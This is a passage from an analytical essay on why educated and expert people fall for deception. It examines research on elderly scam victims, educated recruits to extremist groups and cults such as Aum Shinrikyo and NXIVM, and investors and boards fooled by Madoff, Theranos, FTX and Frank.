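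The two studies don't directly contradict each other, because the Chicago study covered older people and fraud in general, while the newer one covered investors of all ages and only investment scams. Overconfidence could matter mainly for investment scams, where people act on their own opinion of an opportunity, and much less when a caller claims that a grandson is in jail.

It is also unclear whether the confidence or the loss comes first. In Fontes's survey, only 42% of recent victims were confident that they could spot a fraud, compared with 76% of other people. Losing money presumably shook their confidence. If it also lowers people's opinion of their investment knowledge, surveys would miss some victims who were overconfident before their loss, and the 8% figure would understate the danger. Fontes and colleagues noticed a similar problem with information about fraud. People who kept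 up with it had lost money about as often as people who didn't (15% and 12%), possibly because many started reading only after their loss. Researchers would need to measure confidence first and then follow people for several years.

### A staged scam

Researchers in Chicago avoided most of these problems by running a fake scam. Yu, Mottola and colleagues (2023), in *Vulnerability of Older Adults to Government Impersonation Scams*, invented a government agency called the US Retirement Protection Task Force. In late 2021 they posed as this agency and contacted 644 people from a long-running study of ageing, whose average age was 86. Letters, emails and phone calls warned participants of unusual activity on a file connected with their Social Security and Medicare benefits. On the phone, a live agent asked them to confirm personal details.

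Most people (68.5%) never answered or called back. Another 15.1% spoke to the agent but were sceptical, for example asking what the agency was or refusing to give information. The remaining 16.4% either went along with the call unsuspectingly or confirmed details, and nearly three-quarters of this group gave personal information.

| | Didn't answer or call | Sceptical | Not suspicious |
|---|---|---|---|
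| People | 441 | 97 | 106 |
| Average years of education | 16.0 | 15.7 | 16.4 |
| Financial literacy score | 74.7% | 80.0% | 72.8% |
| Lack of scam awareness (1 to 7) | 2.17 | 2.25 | 2.55 |
| Had dementia | 14.3% | 4.1% | 14.2% |

The 16.4% figure understates how vulnerable these people were. Of the 203 who spoke to the agent, 106, just over half, expressed no suspicion or confirmed details. Many of those who didn't speak to the agent may have escaped only because they were out or didn't pick up the phone.

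Education made no measurable difference. The sceptics had slightly less schooling than those who weren't suspicious, and a rough calculation from the averages suggests that, even allowing for chance, sceptics are unlikely to have more than a few months' extra. Any protective effect of education was therefore probably small, at least in this group. But the average of 16 years is equivalent to an American bachelor's degree, so the study included relatively few people with little schooling.

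Sceptics had the highest financial literacy and the highest average score on tests of memory and thinking, though on the second measure they differed clearly only from the people who never answered. When Yu's team left out the 82 people with dementia, the sceptics still scored highest on both measures, but the differences were no longer statistically significant. The groups still differed significantly only in scam awareness. The smaller sample may explain some of the lost significance.

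The researchers measured scam awareness with a short questionnaire. In earlier work on the same group of people, it asked whether they agreed, for example, that they answer the phone whenever it rings, that they have difficulty ending a call from a telemarketer, and that something that sounds too good to be true usually is. Some of these items are about phone manners as much as judgement. It isn't surprising that people who find it hard to hang up on strangers stayed on the line with the caller in this study, and a high IQ may not make hanging up any easier.

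The experiment also had no calls from a real agency for comparison. Some of the sceptics may turn away genuine officials too. Real swindlers might fool more people than the researchers did, because they can use the name of a real agency.

People's accounts of past fraud would have been a poor guide to their behaviour. About 13% of the sceptics said they had been fraud victims before, compared with 7% of those who weren't suspicious. The difference could be due to chance, but in a survey, the sceptics would have looked like the more gullible group, if anything.

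### Losing ability in old age

A study that compares people of different abilities at one moment may not show the effect of one person's decline. A retired engineer can lose a great deal of mental sharpness and still score above average for his age. He may therefore look safe in such a study, although he has become much easier to deceive.

In 2012, Patricia Boyle and colleagues studied the effect of cognitive decline in 420 older people from the Chicago study, none of whom had dementia. The participants had taken cognitive tests every year. Those whose scores had fallen faster were more susceptible to scams according to the questionnaire, even after the researchers adjusted for education and starting scores.

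Susceptibility to scams may be an early sign of dementia. In 2019 Boyle's team reported on 935 people who had no dementia when they first completed the questionnaire. Over about six years, 151 developed Alzheimer's dementia. Each point of lower awareness on the seven-point scale was associated with a 56% higher risk, even after the team adjusted for people's initial cognitive scores. Among participants who had died, low awareness was also associated with more of the protein deposits found in Alzheimer's disease. The disease may affect people's judgement of strangers before it clearly affects their memory test scores. But the questionnaire is too weak to predict what will happen to any one person, and many people who struggle to hang up on telemarketers have always found it difficult.

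A smaller study looked at the gene APOE. People who carry its e4 version have a higher risk of Alzheimer's disease. In 2024 Didem Pehlivanoglu, Natalie Ebner and colleagues gave 182 adults aged 18 to 90 a genetic test, cognitive tests and two phishing tests, one in the laboratory and one with simulated phishing emails in daily life. Older people were more vulnerable, especially those who carried e4 and had poor working memory (the ability to keep information in mind while using it). This finding is plausible but tentative, because a sample of 182 contains few older people with both traits.

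Financial knowledge seems to decline with age more than confidence does. In Samanez-Larkin's study, people in their sixties and seventies had similar financial literacy, but people in their eighties knew less, and those in their nineties less still. Confidence was only slightly lower in the oldest people. The study tested each person only once, so some of the difference may be due to generation rather than age. If individuals do follow this pattern, someone who managed money well for decades may keep trusting their judgement after it has become unreliable, and their relatives may keep trusting it too.

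Cognitive decline might also explain part of the difference between investment and lottery victims in the NASD study. Lottery victims were more likely than non-victims to be over 75 (38% compared with 27%) and to have lost a spouse or partner (35% compared with 9%). In some cases, their low quiz scores may reflect decline rather than a lifelong lack of ability. Widowed people also have no partner at home to tell them the prize is fake.

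Experience probably helps older people avoid deception until their cognitive abilities begin to decline. Older people were better at judging headlines in Sultan's pooled analysis, and employees over 60 were among the least likely to click in Lain's phishing trial. In Fontes's survey, 59% of people aged 50 and over would take the 25% offer, compared with 67% of younger people. According to Diamant's *Americans see fraud everywhere* (2026), younger Americans are more confident that they can spot scams but report more losses.

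### Teaching people about investment fraud

If specific knowledge protects people better than general education does, teaching it should help. Burke, Perez-Arce and colleagues (2021) tested this in a randomised experiment with American adults and found that short online lessons made people better at recognising fraudulent investment offers. The benefit faded, but it lasted at least three months in people who received a second lesson.

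The misinformation game that Maertens and colleagues studied also needed follow-up to keep its effect. People seem to forget warnings about fraud quickly unless something reminds them. The fraud experiment measured how people judged sample offers, so it can't show whether they later lost less money to real swindlers, who might not call until years after the lesson.

Only 12% of people in Fontes's survey actively sought information about fraud, though another 68% read it when they came across it. Banks and brokers could show customers a reminder when they are about to send money to someone new, so that they don't have to remember a lesson from months before. A reminder is less likely to help customers whose judgement is failing. They may be safer if they name a trusted contact in advance, whom the broker can call about a suspicious withdrawal, because this protection doesn't depend on the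 customer noticing that anything is wrong.

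## Educated recruits to cults and extremist movements

Doctors, engineers and scientists have joined groups that most people find absurd or monstrous. Listing them has the same flaw as listing clever fraud victims, because it leaves out everyone who refused to join. Researchers can do better by using membership records to identify as many members as possible, then comparing the share who had a certain education or occupation with the share in the population the group recruited from.

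Even so, a group that recruits on university campuses will have many students, however good students are at resisting recruiters.

### Engineers among Islamist militants

Gambetta and Hertog report in *Engineers of jihad* (2016) that a disproportionate share of Islamist radicals have a background in engineering. Engineers are absent from violent left-wing groups, where social scientists and humanities students are prominent.

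In the research that led to the book, the two researchers listed 404 members of violent Islamist groups in the Muslim world. They found out what 178 of them had studied at university, and 78 had studied engineering. Engineering students made up about 18% of male students in the militants' home countries. At that rate, about 32 of the 178 would have been engineers, so the actual number was 2.4 times as high as expected.

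The researchers also found that the odds of being an engineer were about 3.5 times as high among the militants (78 engineers to 100 others) as among male students (18 to 82). People who read that engineers are "three to four times" over-represented may mistake this for a comparison of shares and overestimate the gap.

Even if none of the militants with missing information were engineers, engineers would still make up 19% of the 404 militants on the list, compared with about 3.5% of working men in the same countries. But only a tiny fraction of engineers ever join such a group.

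One possible explanation is that friends recruit friends, so a group that happened to start in an engineering faculty would fill up with engineers, but engineers were common in several networks that had grown up separately. Another is that recruiters want people who can build bombs, but the researchers found no evidence of this. Most attacks used simple technology, and many engineers in Hamas had management jobs.

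They do cite a British intelligence document that said campus recruiters were targeting people with technical qualifications, especially in engineering and IT. They think the recruiters may have been looking for intelligent people who were willing to accept authority, rather than for technical skills. That would still be selection by recruiters, so it could account for some of the engineers.

They prefer an explanation that combines blocked careers with a certain mindset. Engineering is a prestigious degree in the Middle East, and many ambitious graduates could not find suitable work when the region's economies faltered in the 1980s. Saudi Arabia fits this account because engineers had good job prospects there, and only 2 of 20 Saudi militants whose field of study was known were engineers. Engineering may also attract people who like order and clear answers. In a 1984 survey of American academics,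 46% of male engineers were both religious and conservative, a higher share than in any other field.

The evidence that poor career prospects draw engineers to extremism is stronger than the evidence that their mindset does, because the evidence on mindset relies partly on American professors, who are a poor substitute for students in Cairo. In a survey of 16 mostly Western countries, engineers were no more religious than other graduates, although 13.9% were both religious and right-wing, compared with an expected 9.4%. Neither explanation implies that engineers are easier to deceive, since an unemployed engineer who hates his government may understand exactly what he is joining.

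### Education and political violence

Krueger and Malečková (2003), in *Education, Poverty and Terrorism*, tested the common belief that ignorance and poverty produce terrorists. They compared 129 dead fighters from the Lebanese group Hezbollah, whose biographies had appeared in its newspaper, with 120,796 Lebanese people of similar age. Among fighters whose education was known, 47% had at least attended secondary school, compared with 38% of the comparison group. The fighters were no more likely to have gone to university (14% compared with 15%).

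Many of the fighters came from Beirut, where people are better educated than in the rest of Lebanon. Once the researchers adjusted for region and age, the difference in education was no longer statistically significant. The results are therefore better evidence against the idea that fighters are uneducated than for the idea that education makes people join.

Krueger and Malečková also describe research by Claude Berrebi, who found that Palestinian suicide bombers were much more likely than other Palestinians of similar age to have attended college. This comparison included only 44 bombers.

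Missing data are a serious problem for all these studies. The table shows how much the results depend on assumptions about people whose education is unknown.

| Group | Measure | Share of those with known education | Share if all the others lacked it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 404 Islamist militants in the Muslim world | Some higher education | 69% | 49% |
| 265 Islamist extremists in the West | Some higher education | 61% | 12% |
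| 129 Hezbollah fighters | Secondary school or more | 47% | 29% |

The last column rests on an extreme assumption. The first result holds even under that assumption, because only about 12% of young people in the Arab world entered higher education in the 1980s, but the result for Hezbollah would reverse. For the Western group, the lower figure is probably closer to the truth. Journalists covered these plots intensively and would probably have mentioned a degree, and all 38 people for whom only an occupation was known had non-professional jobs.

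Groups can also turn volunteers away. A Hamas leader told Nasra Hassan, a United Nations relief worker who interviewed nearly 250 militants and their associates, that his biggest problem was the number of young men asking to go on suicide missions. Suppose 1,000 people volunteer and 200 of them have been to college, the same share as in the population. If the group accepts one in ten of the college-educated volunteers and one in forty of the rest, it will take 20 of each. Half of its bombers will then be college-educated, even though education made no difference to who volunteered.

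### Movements whose recruits have less education

The pattern is the opposite in the Netherlands, where NSCR, a Dutch crime research institute, linked the records of 279 terrorism suspects to national population data and found that they were relatively poorly educated. *How unique are terrorist suspects* compared Dutch suspects with their siblings, which largely removes differences in family background. It found that the suspects had lower socio-economic status, particularly because fewer had jobs, and that they resembled other criminal suspects more than they resembled their siblings.

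Some extremists may have little education because they left it for the cause. *Contextualizing involvement in terrorist violence by considering non-significant findings* compares radicalised people who took part in terrorist violence with others who didn't. Of the 123 people for whom this information was available, 49 had abandoned their education while they were becoming radicalised. The two groups did not clearly differ in how many had finished a degree beforehand (14.0% of the violent group and 15.5% of the others).

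British results are mixed. *The Base Rate Study* cites research finding that 54 UK-based jihadist terrorists were more educated than the general population. They were also younger, and younger people in Britain tend to have spent longer in education, so age could explain part of the difference. The study also cites a comparison in which terrorists were generally less educated than people with extreme but non-violent beliefs.

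American extremists seem to have fairly ordinary levels of education. *Profiles of Individual Radicalization in the United States (PIRUS)*, from the terrorism research consortium START, covers more than 3,500 violent and non-violent extremists between 1948 and 2022. According to START, most came from middle-class backgrounds and had at least some college education. More than half of American adults today also have at least some college education, so this doesn't show that extremists are unusually well educated.

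A newer database, described in *Domestic Terrorism Offender-Level Database (DTOLD)* (McBride, Strayer and colleagues, 2025), covers only people who carried out attacks. It contains public information on 319 Americans who committed non-Islamist attacks between 2001 and 2020. The researchers looked for typical life histories among the attackers and found none. They found that 14% had finished only high school and 17% had some college or trade school, but they could not determine the education of many others. Missing data also make the employment figures hard to interpret. The text puts regular employment at 46% and the chart puts it at 27%, apparently because the text excludes the 40% of attackers whose employment was unknown.

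*Perspectives on Violent Extremism* (Rostami, Mondani and colleagues, 2025) used Swedish government registers and found that violent extremists on the far right and far left had different patterns of education and employment from their counterparts abroad. *Cognitive and behavioral radicalization* (Wolfowicz, Litmanovitz and colleagues, 2021) pooled 127 studies from developed countries and found that background characteristics generally had the weakest links with radical attitudes and behaviour, while psychological traits and factors associated with ordinary crime had stronger ones. A person's level of education therefore does little to predict whether they will join an extremist movement.

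### Joining without being deceived

Even a complete membership record would not show whether anyone had been deceived, because some recruits know what a group does and want to help. In the early 1980s, members of an Israeli underground attacked Palestinians in the occupied territories. Krueger and Malečková listed 27 people closely involved, including teachers, engineers, a chemist and a combat pilot. Nothing in their account suggests that a leader had tricked the members about the group's aims.

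Educated people may also support a violent cause before any recruiter reaches them, in which case the recruiter has little need to deceive them. In a poll of 1,357 Palestinians in December 2001, supporters of armed attacks on Israeli targets outnumbered opponents by 68 percentage points among people educated beyond secondary school, and by 46 points among those who could not read.

The records also omit people whom the authorities never identified. McBride and colleagues could not find a perpetrator for 237 of the 599 attacks in the period they studied. If better-educated attackers are better at avoiding capture, the database makes attackers look less educated than they are.

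Cult leaders, too, want bright, obedient followers who can raise money, run businesses and bring in others, according to Janja Lalich, a sociologist who studies cults. Professionals probably face more recruitment attempts as a result, much as people with savings attract investment swindlers. Whether recruits were deceived depends on what their particular group told them.

### Aum Shinrikyo

On 20 March 1995, members of the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo released the nerve gas sarin on five Tokyo subway trains, killing 13 people and injuring thousands. One of the five attackers was a doctor and the other four had scientific training. The Los Angeles Times (1995) described chemists, biologists, doctors and computer programmers who were helping the group prepare for the end of the world.

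Lalich says that Aum's members were far better educated than average, but its famous members are a misleading sample. The leaders needed chemists to make sarin, so the members who became known for making it were bound to include scientists. In 1994, the cult also tried and failed to recruit Russian chemical-weapons engineers.

Much of what is known about how these people joined comes from their trials. *A Guilty Verdict for the Last Aum Defendant* (2015), by a journalist who attended many of the hearings, describes a man with a postgraduate degree in physics who had been offered a research job at a leading company. He was already a member but didn't intend to give up his career. The cult's leader, Shoko Asahara, asked him who would save the world if young people like him didn't. He turned down the job, cut himself off from his family, and six years later took part in the subway attack.

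Another man first visited an Aum building to persuade a friend to leave. He distrusted religion and didn't want an ordinary office job. Once inside, he found the talk of Armageddon convincing and liked the idea of saving humanity. He later received a death sentence for his part in several of the cult's murders.

According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Aum Shinrikyo*, Asahara called himself the first "enlightened one" since Buddha and preached that only his followers would survive the coming apocalypse. The cult also gave members apparent evidence for these false beliefs. During yoga, some saw bright lights or felt energy rushing through their bodies. Other people who practise yoga or meditation report the same experiences, but Aum taught its members that they came from Asahara's powers. It later used LSD to produce similar effects more quickly.

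Aum taught its members that doubt was a sign of their own spiritual failure, so they learned to hide the doubts they couldn't get rid of. This could discourage even a physicist from looking for another explanation. Noticing a problem, which Stanovich considers essential, was therefore not enough. Members also slept very little, received no outside news and feared eternal damnation if they disobeyed. These methods work on fear and exhaustion as well as beliefs, so intelligence may offer little protection against them.

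The attackers knew the sarin was deadly when they released it. Their false belief was about what the killing meant. Aum taught that a murder ordered by Asahara was a form of salvation, and knowledge of chemistry did not help them judge that claim.

Many former members expressed regret after their arrest, often once they had heard the victims' families speak in court. Defendants facing a possible death sentence had an obvious reason to blame mind control, although the courts did not accept it as grounds for leniency. The departure of members who were never charged is better evidence that many had been misled. The World Religions and Spirituality Project's *Aum Shinrikyō Timeline* estimates that 80% to 90% of members left after the attack. Some may have left out of fear or shame, but others probably had not known what their leaders were doing.

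### NXIVM

NXIVM, a company based near Albany, New York, sold self-improvement courses to business people and other professionals. Its clients and members included heiresses, actors and doctors. In 2019 a federal jury convicted its founder, Keith Raniere, of crimes including racketeering, sex trafficking and forced labour conspiracy, and a judge later sentenced him to 120 years in prison.

The deception was clearest in a secret group within NXIVM whose members called themselves "masters" and "slaves". Prosecutors showed that recruiters presented it as a women's group and concealed that Raniere was in charge. Members were branded with a symbol that contained his initials, though some believed it stood for the four elements. Thinking carefully about the group's stated purpose would not have revealed who ran it.

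Before learning much about the group, recruits had to hand over "collateral", such as nude photographs or damaging statements about their families. After that, Raniere no longer depended on their believing him, because a woman who worked out the truth still had to fear that the group would release her collateral if she left.

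## Investors and boards deceived by Madoff, Theranos and FTX

Professional investors can demand accounts, call the auditor and hire specialists, whereas recruits to Aum and NXIVM had little chance to check what their leaders told them. In several large frauds, official reports and court testimony also identify skilled people who examined the same offer and declined it, which makes these cases more informative than ones where only the victims are known.

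### Madoff

Bernard Madoff, a former chairman of the Nasdaq stock exchange, managed money for charities, banks and wealthy families. In December 2008 he admitted to running a Ponzi scheme, which pays earlier investors with money from later ones. More than 15,400 investors lost $64.8 billion in paper wealth, according to the prosecutors' estimate in McElhaney's *There Was No Money Machine That Could Pay These Returns* (2021).

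Madoff said he bought 30 to 35 large American stocks and used options to limit the risk. He supposedly sold call options, which bring in a fee but give away any gains above a set price, and bought put options, which pay out if the market falls below a set level. Between those two levels, an investor using this strategy should still lose money when the stocks fall.

Harry Markopolos, who managed options at a Boston firm, looked into Madoff because his employer wanted to offer the same strategy. He reported his doubts to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American markets regulator, in May 2000. His papers, in the SEC's *Requested Files* (2001), show that Madoff had reported losses in only 3 of 87 months, while the market had fallen in 26. When the market fell 14.6% in August 1998, Madoff reported a gain of 0.3%.

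If the options had halved the chance of a losing month, from about 30% to 15%, Madoff should have had about 13 losing months. The chance of three or fewer would be about 1 in 2,000 if the months were independent. Among thousands of funds, one or two might do that well by chance.

The volume of options was harder to explain away. Madoff's strategy required options on as much stock as he held. On 2 May 2000, the Chicago exchange had 102,745 outstanding call contracts on the index he claimed to use, each worth 100 times the index level of 776.75:

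102,745 × 100 × $776.75 ≈ $8.0 billion

Markopolos thought Madoff was managing between $3 billion and $7 billion this way, which would have required 38% to 88% of all these call options. This became impossible as the fund grew. In the House Committee on Financial Services' *Assessing the Madoff Ponzi Scheme and Regulatory Failures* (2009), Markopolos says that Madoff's fund was several times the size of the entire market for these options, and that anyone could check this in the Wall Street Journal. The finance professor Jayanth Varma agrees that the market was too small, and adds that the strategy would have earned about as much as safe government bills.

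Markopolos sounded more certain after Madoff's confession than before it. In *Testimony of Harry Markopolos, CFA, CFE* (2009), he says he had proved the fraud mathematically in less than four hours. But in his earlier papers he told the SEC that he had no hard evidence, and he acknowledged that Madoff might be exceptionally talented or lucky, or might be making real profits in some other way, such as front-running (trading ahead of customers' orders). His calculations showed that the advertised strategy could not produce the returns, but not that the returns were invented.

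An investor could recognize that Madoff's account of his strategy was false and still give him money. McElhaney reports that many people disbelieved the account but thought Madoff had some genuine edge. Experts who thought this were still deceived, even though they had detected one of his deceptions.

### What the SEC didn't check

The SEC received six substantial complaints about Madoff between 1992 and 2008, including several versions of one from Markopolos. Its Inspector General, David Kotz, told the Senate in *Written Testimony of H. David Kotz* (2009) that the agency had carried out two investigations and three examinations without ever confirming Madoff's trades with an independent third party.

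In 1992, examiners wanted records from the Depository Trust Company, which keeps track of who holds American securities, but got them from Madoff instead. In a later examination, staff drafted a letter asking another body for trading data but never sent it because they thought the data would take too long to review. In another examination, a financial institution replied that Madoff's account had shown no activity during the period in question, and nobody followed up.

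Madoff expected the SEC to catch him in 2006. According to the ABA Journal, he thought investigators would call the Depository Trust Company on the Monday and that it would be "game over", but they didn't call.

Markopolos thought the SEC had the wrong kind of expertise to catch Madoff. *SEC incompetence and secrecy over Madoff enrages Congress* reports that he said a team of lawyers sent to look at derivatives (contracts such as options) would not find a fraud. Kotz also found that many of the staff were inexperienced. But nobody needs to understand derivatives to see a problem when a fund supposedly worth billions has made no trades. The examiners had also focused on whether Madoff was front-running and paid little attention to evidence of anything else.

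### Who stayed away from Madoff

Kotz found that many private firms had decided against investing after only basic checks, because of the same warning signs that the SEC dismissed. The French bank Société Générale blacklisted Madoff in 2003 because his numbers didn't make sense. Aksia, a firm that advises investors, warned its clients about him in 2007. According to McElhaney, Aksia interviewed Madoff's former traders and hired a private investigator to watch his auditor's office for three weeks. The auditing firm had one active accountant and a 78-year-old partner living in Florida.

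Even Aksia wasn't certain that Madoff was running a fraud. In its report, it listed fraud as one of four possibilities and asked how anyone could have fooled so many people, including the SEC, for so long.

Some investors found the same problems and invested anyway. Markopolos told the SEC that a London fund asked to send in outside accountants, was told that only Madoff's brother could audit the performance, and still invested more than $200 million because the returns were so steady. In *Madoff fraud puts focus on due diligence*, a banker says that most institutions have lists of acceptable auditors and administrators, so they would have had to overrule their own policies to invest with Madoff.

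Madoff only partly deceived Renaissance Technologies, one of the world's most successful quantitative hedge funds. Varma quotes the firm's internal emails from 2003 in *Madoff and Renaissance Technologies*. Staff analysed Madoff's reported trades and decided that his prices were too good to come from any legitimate method they knew. Some wanted to sell the whole investment, others were reassured that Madoff had survived an SEC investigation, and the firm sold half.

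A bank's doubts did not always protect its clients either. Private Banker International reports that Credit Suisse had urged clients to withdraw their money from Madoff more than eight years earlier, but its clients still lost almost $1 billion.

Many doubters also kept quiet. Doran reports in *How Bernie Madoff made off with billions* that papers Markopolos gave the SEC suggest the heads of equity derivatives research at Citigroup and Goldman Sachs distrusted Madoff's returns. They told friends and colleagues but not the authorities, so other investors could see who had trusted Madoff but not who had turned him down.

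### Victims with shared ties

Markopolos called the scheme an affinity fraud, which spreads through a community whose members trust each other. Madoff was Jewish and took money from many Jewish families and charities. In Europe, funds that passed money to him used aristocrats to recruit other aristocrats.

Research on other Ponzi schemes suggests that such ties help swindlers. *Who Gets Swindled in Ponzi Schemes?* (Deason, Rajgopal and Waymire, 2015) found that American schemes tended to last longer or take in more money when the swindler and victims had such a tie, and also when the swindler paid others to recruit. The study compares successful schemes with less successful ones, so it can't show whether people with close ties are more gullible or just hear more pitches.

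Madoff's victims were also concentrated geographically. *Madoff rip-off shattered investment behavior* (2017) describes a study that located more than 10,000 of them, mostly in the north-eastern United States, parts of California and around Miami. Many rich people live in these places, so the pattern doesn't prove that friends recruited friends. The study, Gurun, Stoffman and Yonker's *Trust Busting* (2018), found that people in the affected communities withdrew money from other investment advisers after the fraud, and suggests that the loss of trust spread through social networks. Trust in Madoff could have spread the same way.

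### Theranos

Elizabeth Holmes founded Theranos in 2003, when she was 19. She claimed that its machines could run a wide range of blood tests on a few drops from a fingertip. Investors put in more than $700 million, and in 2014 they valued the company at about $9 billion.

Theranos's board included two former secretaries of state, Henry Kissinger and George Shultz, as well as a former defence secretary, retired military commanders and a former head of Wells Fargo. Two members had medical training. Bill Frist had been a heart surgeon before he became a senator, and William Foege was an epidemiologist who had run the Centers for Disease Control. Neither specialised in laboratory testing, so although the board was well qualified to help win a military contract, it was not qualified to judge whether the company's blood tests were accurate.

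Theranos's largest investors were mostly rich families with no background in diagnostics. The Waltons, heirs to Walmart, invested about $150 million, Rupert Murdoch more than $120 million and the DeVos family $100 million. Lisa Peterson, who handled the DeVos investment, testified at Holmes's trial that her office had avoided checking too much because it might upset Holmes and lose its invitation to invest.

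Peterson had also relied on a report that praised the technology and carried the logo of the drug company Pfizer. Holmes admitted in court that she had added the logo herself. A call to Pfizer might have revealed that it had assessed Theranos years earlier, and that its scientist Shane Weber, according to his testimony, had found Theranos's answers evasive and recommended against working with the company.

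Several specialist investors declined to invest in Theranos. The journalist John Carreyrou reports in *Bad Blood* that partners at MedVenture Associates, which invested in medical technology, asked Holmes how her device differed from an existing one, and that she walked out when she couldn't answer. Google's venture capital arm sent an employee to have a Theranos test at a Walgreens pharmacy, where staff wanted to take blood from a vein, which the company claimed to have made unnecessary. Bill Maris, who ran the fund, told this story only after Carreyrou had published his first articles about Theranos in 2015, when having declined to invest reflected well on the fund.

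Health expertise didn't protect every investor. Partner Fund Management, a hedge fund with health-care specialists, invested about $96 million in Theranos in 2014 and later sued the company for lying to it. The fund's specialists could ask the right questions, but they depended on Theranos for the answers.

Walgreens ignored its own expert's doubts about Theranos. Carreyrou reports that Kevin Hunter, a laboratory consultant Walgreens had hired, became suspicious when Theranos wouldn't let him see its laboratory or compare its results with another laboratory's. When he raised his concerns, a Walgreens executive replied that the company couldn't risk losing the deal to its rival CVS and the technology turning out to be real.

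In February 2015 John Ioannidis, a professor at Stanford, pointed out in a medical journal that Theranos had published almost nothing that other researchers could examine. That October, with help from former employees, John Carreyrou reported in the Wall Street Journal that the company ran most of its tests on other manufacturers' machines. Government inspectors then found practices in its laboratory that put patients in immediate danger.

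In 2016, researchers at Mount Sinai hospital in New York published the kind of comparison Hunter had wanted. They had sent 60 healthy adults to Theranos and to two ordinary laboratories, and Theranos reported abnormal results 1.6 times as often as the other two. Any investor could have paid for a smaller version of this test. In 2022 a jury convicted Holmes of defrauding investors, and a judge sentenced her to more than 11 years in prison.

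### FTX

Sam Bankman-Fried founded the cryptocurrency exchange FTX in 2019, and less than three years later investors valued it at $32 billion. FTX had secretly let his trading firm, Alameda Research, spend customers' deposits. When customers tried to withdraw their money in November 2022, about $8 billion was missing. A jury convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud in 2023, and a judge sentenced him to 25 years in prison.

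FTX's investors had checked more than most of those in Theranos. Temasek, which invests for the government of Singapore, said it had spent about eight months examining FTX. It had reviewed audited accounts that showed a profit and had spoken to employees and other investors. It wrote off its entire $275 million investment. The venture capital firm Sequoia wrote off about $214 million and said its research had been rigorous.

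After FTX collapsed, John Ray, who had overseen Enron's liquidation, took over the company. In a sworn declaration to the bankruptcy court, he wrote that he had never seen such a complete failure of corporate controls. The group had no accurate list of its bank accounts, many of its companies had never held a board meeting, and supervisors approved payments by posting emoji in an online chat. He also had serious doubts about the audited accounts.

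An outsider could have spotted some of these problems. Matt Huang, whose firm Paradigm specialises in cryptocurrency, testified that he had worried about FTX's lack of a proper board and about whether Alameda got special treatment on the exchange. Bankman-Fried told him that it didn't. Paradigm invested $278 million in total and lost it all. Huang knew the field and asked the right question, but he relied on the answer from Bankman-Fried, who had the strongest reason to lie.

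Another investor, Chamath Palihapitiya, said he had suggested that FTX create a board and give written assurances about dealings with related companies, and that FTX had rudely refused. Like Maris, he described this only after the collapse. Other warnings came earlier. About half of Alameda's staff left in 2018, some because of how Bankman-Fried handled risk and money, and the short seller Marc Cohodes publicly attacked FTX in 2022. But the report that started FTX's collapse, by the news site CoinDesk, relied on a leaked Alameda balance sheet that most investors had never seen.

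### Frank

In 2021 JPMorgan Chase paid $175 million for Frank, a company that helped American students apply for financial aid. Its founder, Charlie Javice, claimed it had more than four million customers, but it had fewer than 300,000.

JPMorgan did ask for proof. Javice asked Frank's chief engineer to generate a customer list, but he testified that he refused. She then paid a mathematics professor $18,000 to create one. She said that privacy concerns prevented her from giving the bank the names directly, so a data company checked the list instead. The company confirmed the number of records and that the fields were filled in, but not that the people existed.

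JPMorgan discovered the deception after the purchase, when it emailed 400,000 of the supposed customers and only 28% of the messages arrived. In 2025 a jury convicted Javice of fraud and a judge sentenced her to about seven years in prison. The judge also blamed the bank for its poor checks. JPMorgan had people who could have designed a better check, such as contacting a random sample of customers through a third party before paying.

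### What the people who declined did differently

In these cases, investors relied on checks that other people had supposedly made. Suppose five investors each have a 60% chance of spotting a fraud. If they check independently, the chance that all five miss it is 0.4⁵, or about 1%. If four of them copy the first, it is 40%. Madoff exploited this reliance on others' checks by telling hesitant investors that the SEC had examined him.

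Those who declined to invest still relied on other people, as every investor must. Aksia, for instance, could not audit Madoff, but it found out whether his auditor could. Temasek's experience with FTX shows that even this approach has limits, since real accountants had signed FTX's accounts.

Status misled people when it came from the wrong field. Kruglanski and Thompson are right that credentials can be evidence, but Kissinger's were evidence of expertise in diplomacy. Madoff's were harder to dismiss because he was an expert on stock trading. Investors who turned him down also knew his reputation, so they can't have escaped simply because it impressed them less. They had other evidence to weigh against it, such as the missing options trades or the tiny auditing firm.

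Fear of losing access is clearest in Peterson's testimony and Walgreens's decision. Markopolos also met 14 private banks and funds in France and Switzerland that all boasted of special access to Madoff, who was supposedly closed to new investors. Many of the funds that passed money to Madoff had a financial reason not to look closely as well. He took no management fee and let them charge their clients large fees, which they would have lost by leaving. Aksia's clients paid it for advice, which made it easier for Aksia to give them bad news.

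Expertise in the right field helped, but less reliably than Markopolos's story suggests. Options specialists saw through Madoff's strategy, and several medical investors rejected Theranos. But Renaissance, Partner Fund Management and Paradigm also had relevant expertise, and each put money into one of the frauds. Expert investors knew what to ask, but this protected them only if they could get the answer from someone the swindler didn't control and were willing to act on it. This may also be why victims of investment fraud can do well on a finance quiz.

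### Accepting some fraud

A diversified investor can reasonably choose not to look for every fraud. Suppose a venture capital fund puts $10 million into each of 100 young companies, two of which are frauds. If a deeper investigation costs $250,000 per company and catches one of the two, the fund spends $25 million to save $10 million. It may also lose good deals to faster rivals. The fund can lose only what it puts into a company, while one great success can return many times that amount.

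The losses fit this defence fairly well. Temasek's FTX investment was 0.09% of its portfolio. Sequoia told its investors that the main fund involved had put less than 3% of its capital into FTX and had gains of about $7.5 billion elsewhere. In 2003, Renaissance's staff similarly calculated that losing the whole Madoff investment would wipe out 80% of that year's profits, and they halved the risk.

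However, the defence doesn't excuse skipping checks that take almost no effort, such as calling Pfizer. Nor does it apply to people who hadn't diversified. Markopolos said his team had never imagined that individuals and charities would give Madoff all their money. When a fund knowingly accepts some risk of fraud, customers may still take its investment as a sign that someone has checked the company. Many FTX customers, unlike Sequoia, could not afford to lose the money they had put in.

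Suspicion can also lead investors to reject honest companies, and these cases can't show how often that happens because all the companies were frauds. Renaissance's own Medallion fund is secretive, closed to outsiders and famous for returns that nobody has copied. An investor who rejected everything that looked like Madoff's fund would have rejected Medallion as well. To tell whether the investors who avoided the frauds were good judges or just cautious, researchers would need to know which honest companies they also turned down, and few investors keep or publish such a list. Independent checks are less likely than general suspicion to rule out honest funds. A check with the Depository Trust Company would have found no sign of most of Madoff's supposed trades, but an honest fund's records would have matched.

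## Scientists deceived by mediums and psychics

Several leading scientists tested mediums in person and concluded that the mediums' powers were real. Scientists running such tests have a much better chance of finding the truth than Madoff's investors had, because they can choose the room, build the equipment and repeat the experiment.

### Crookes's cage and his galvanometer

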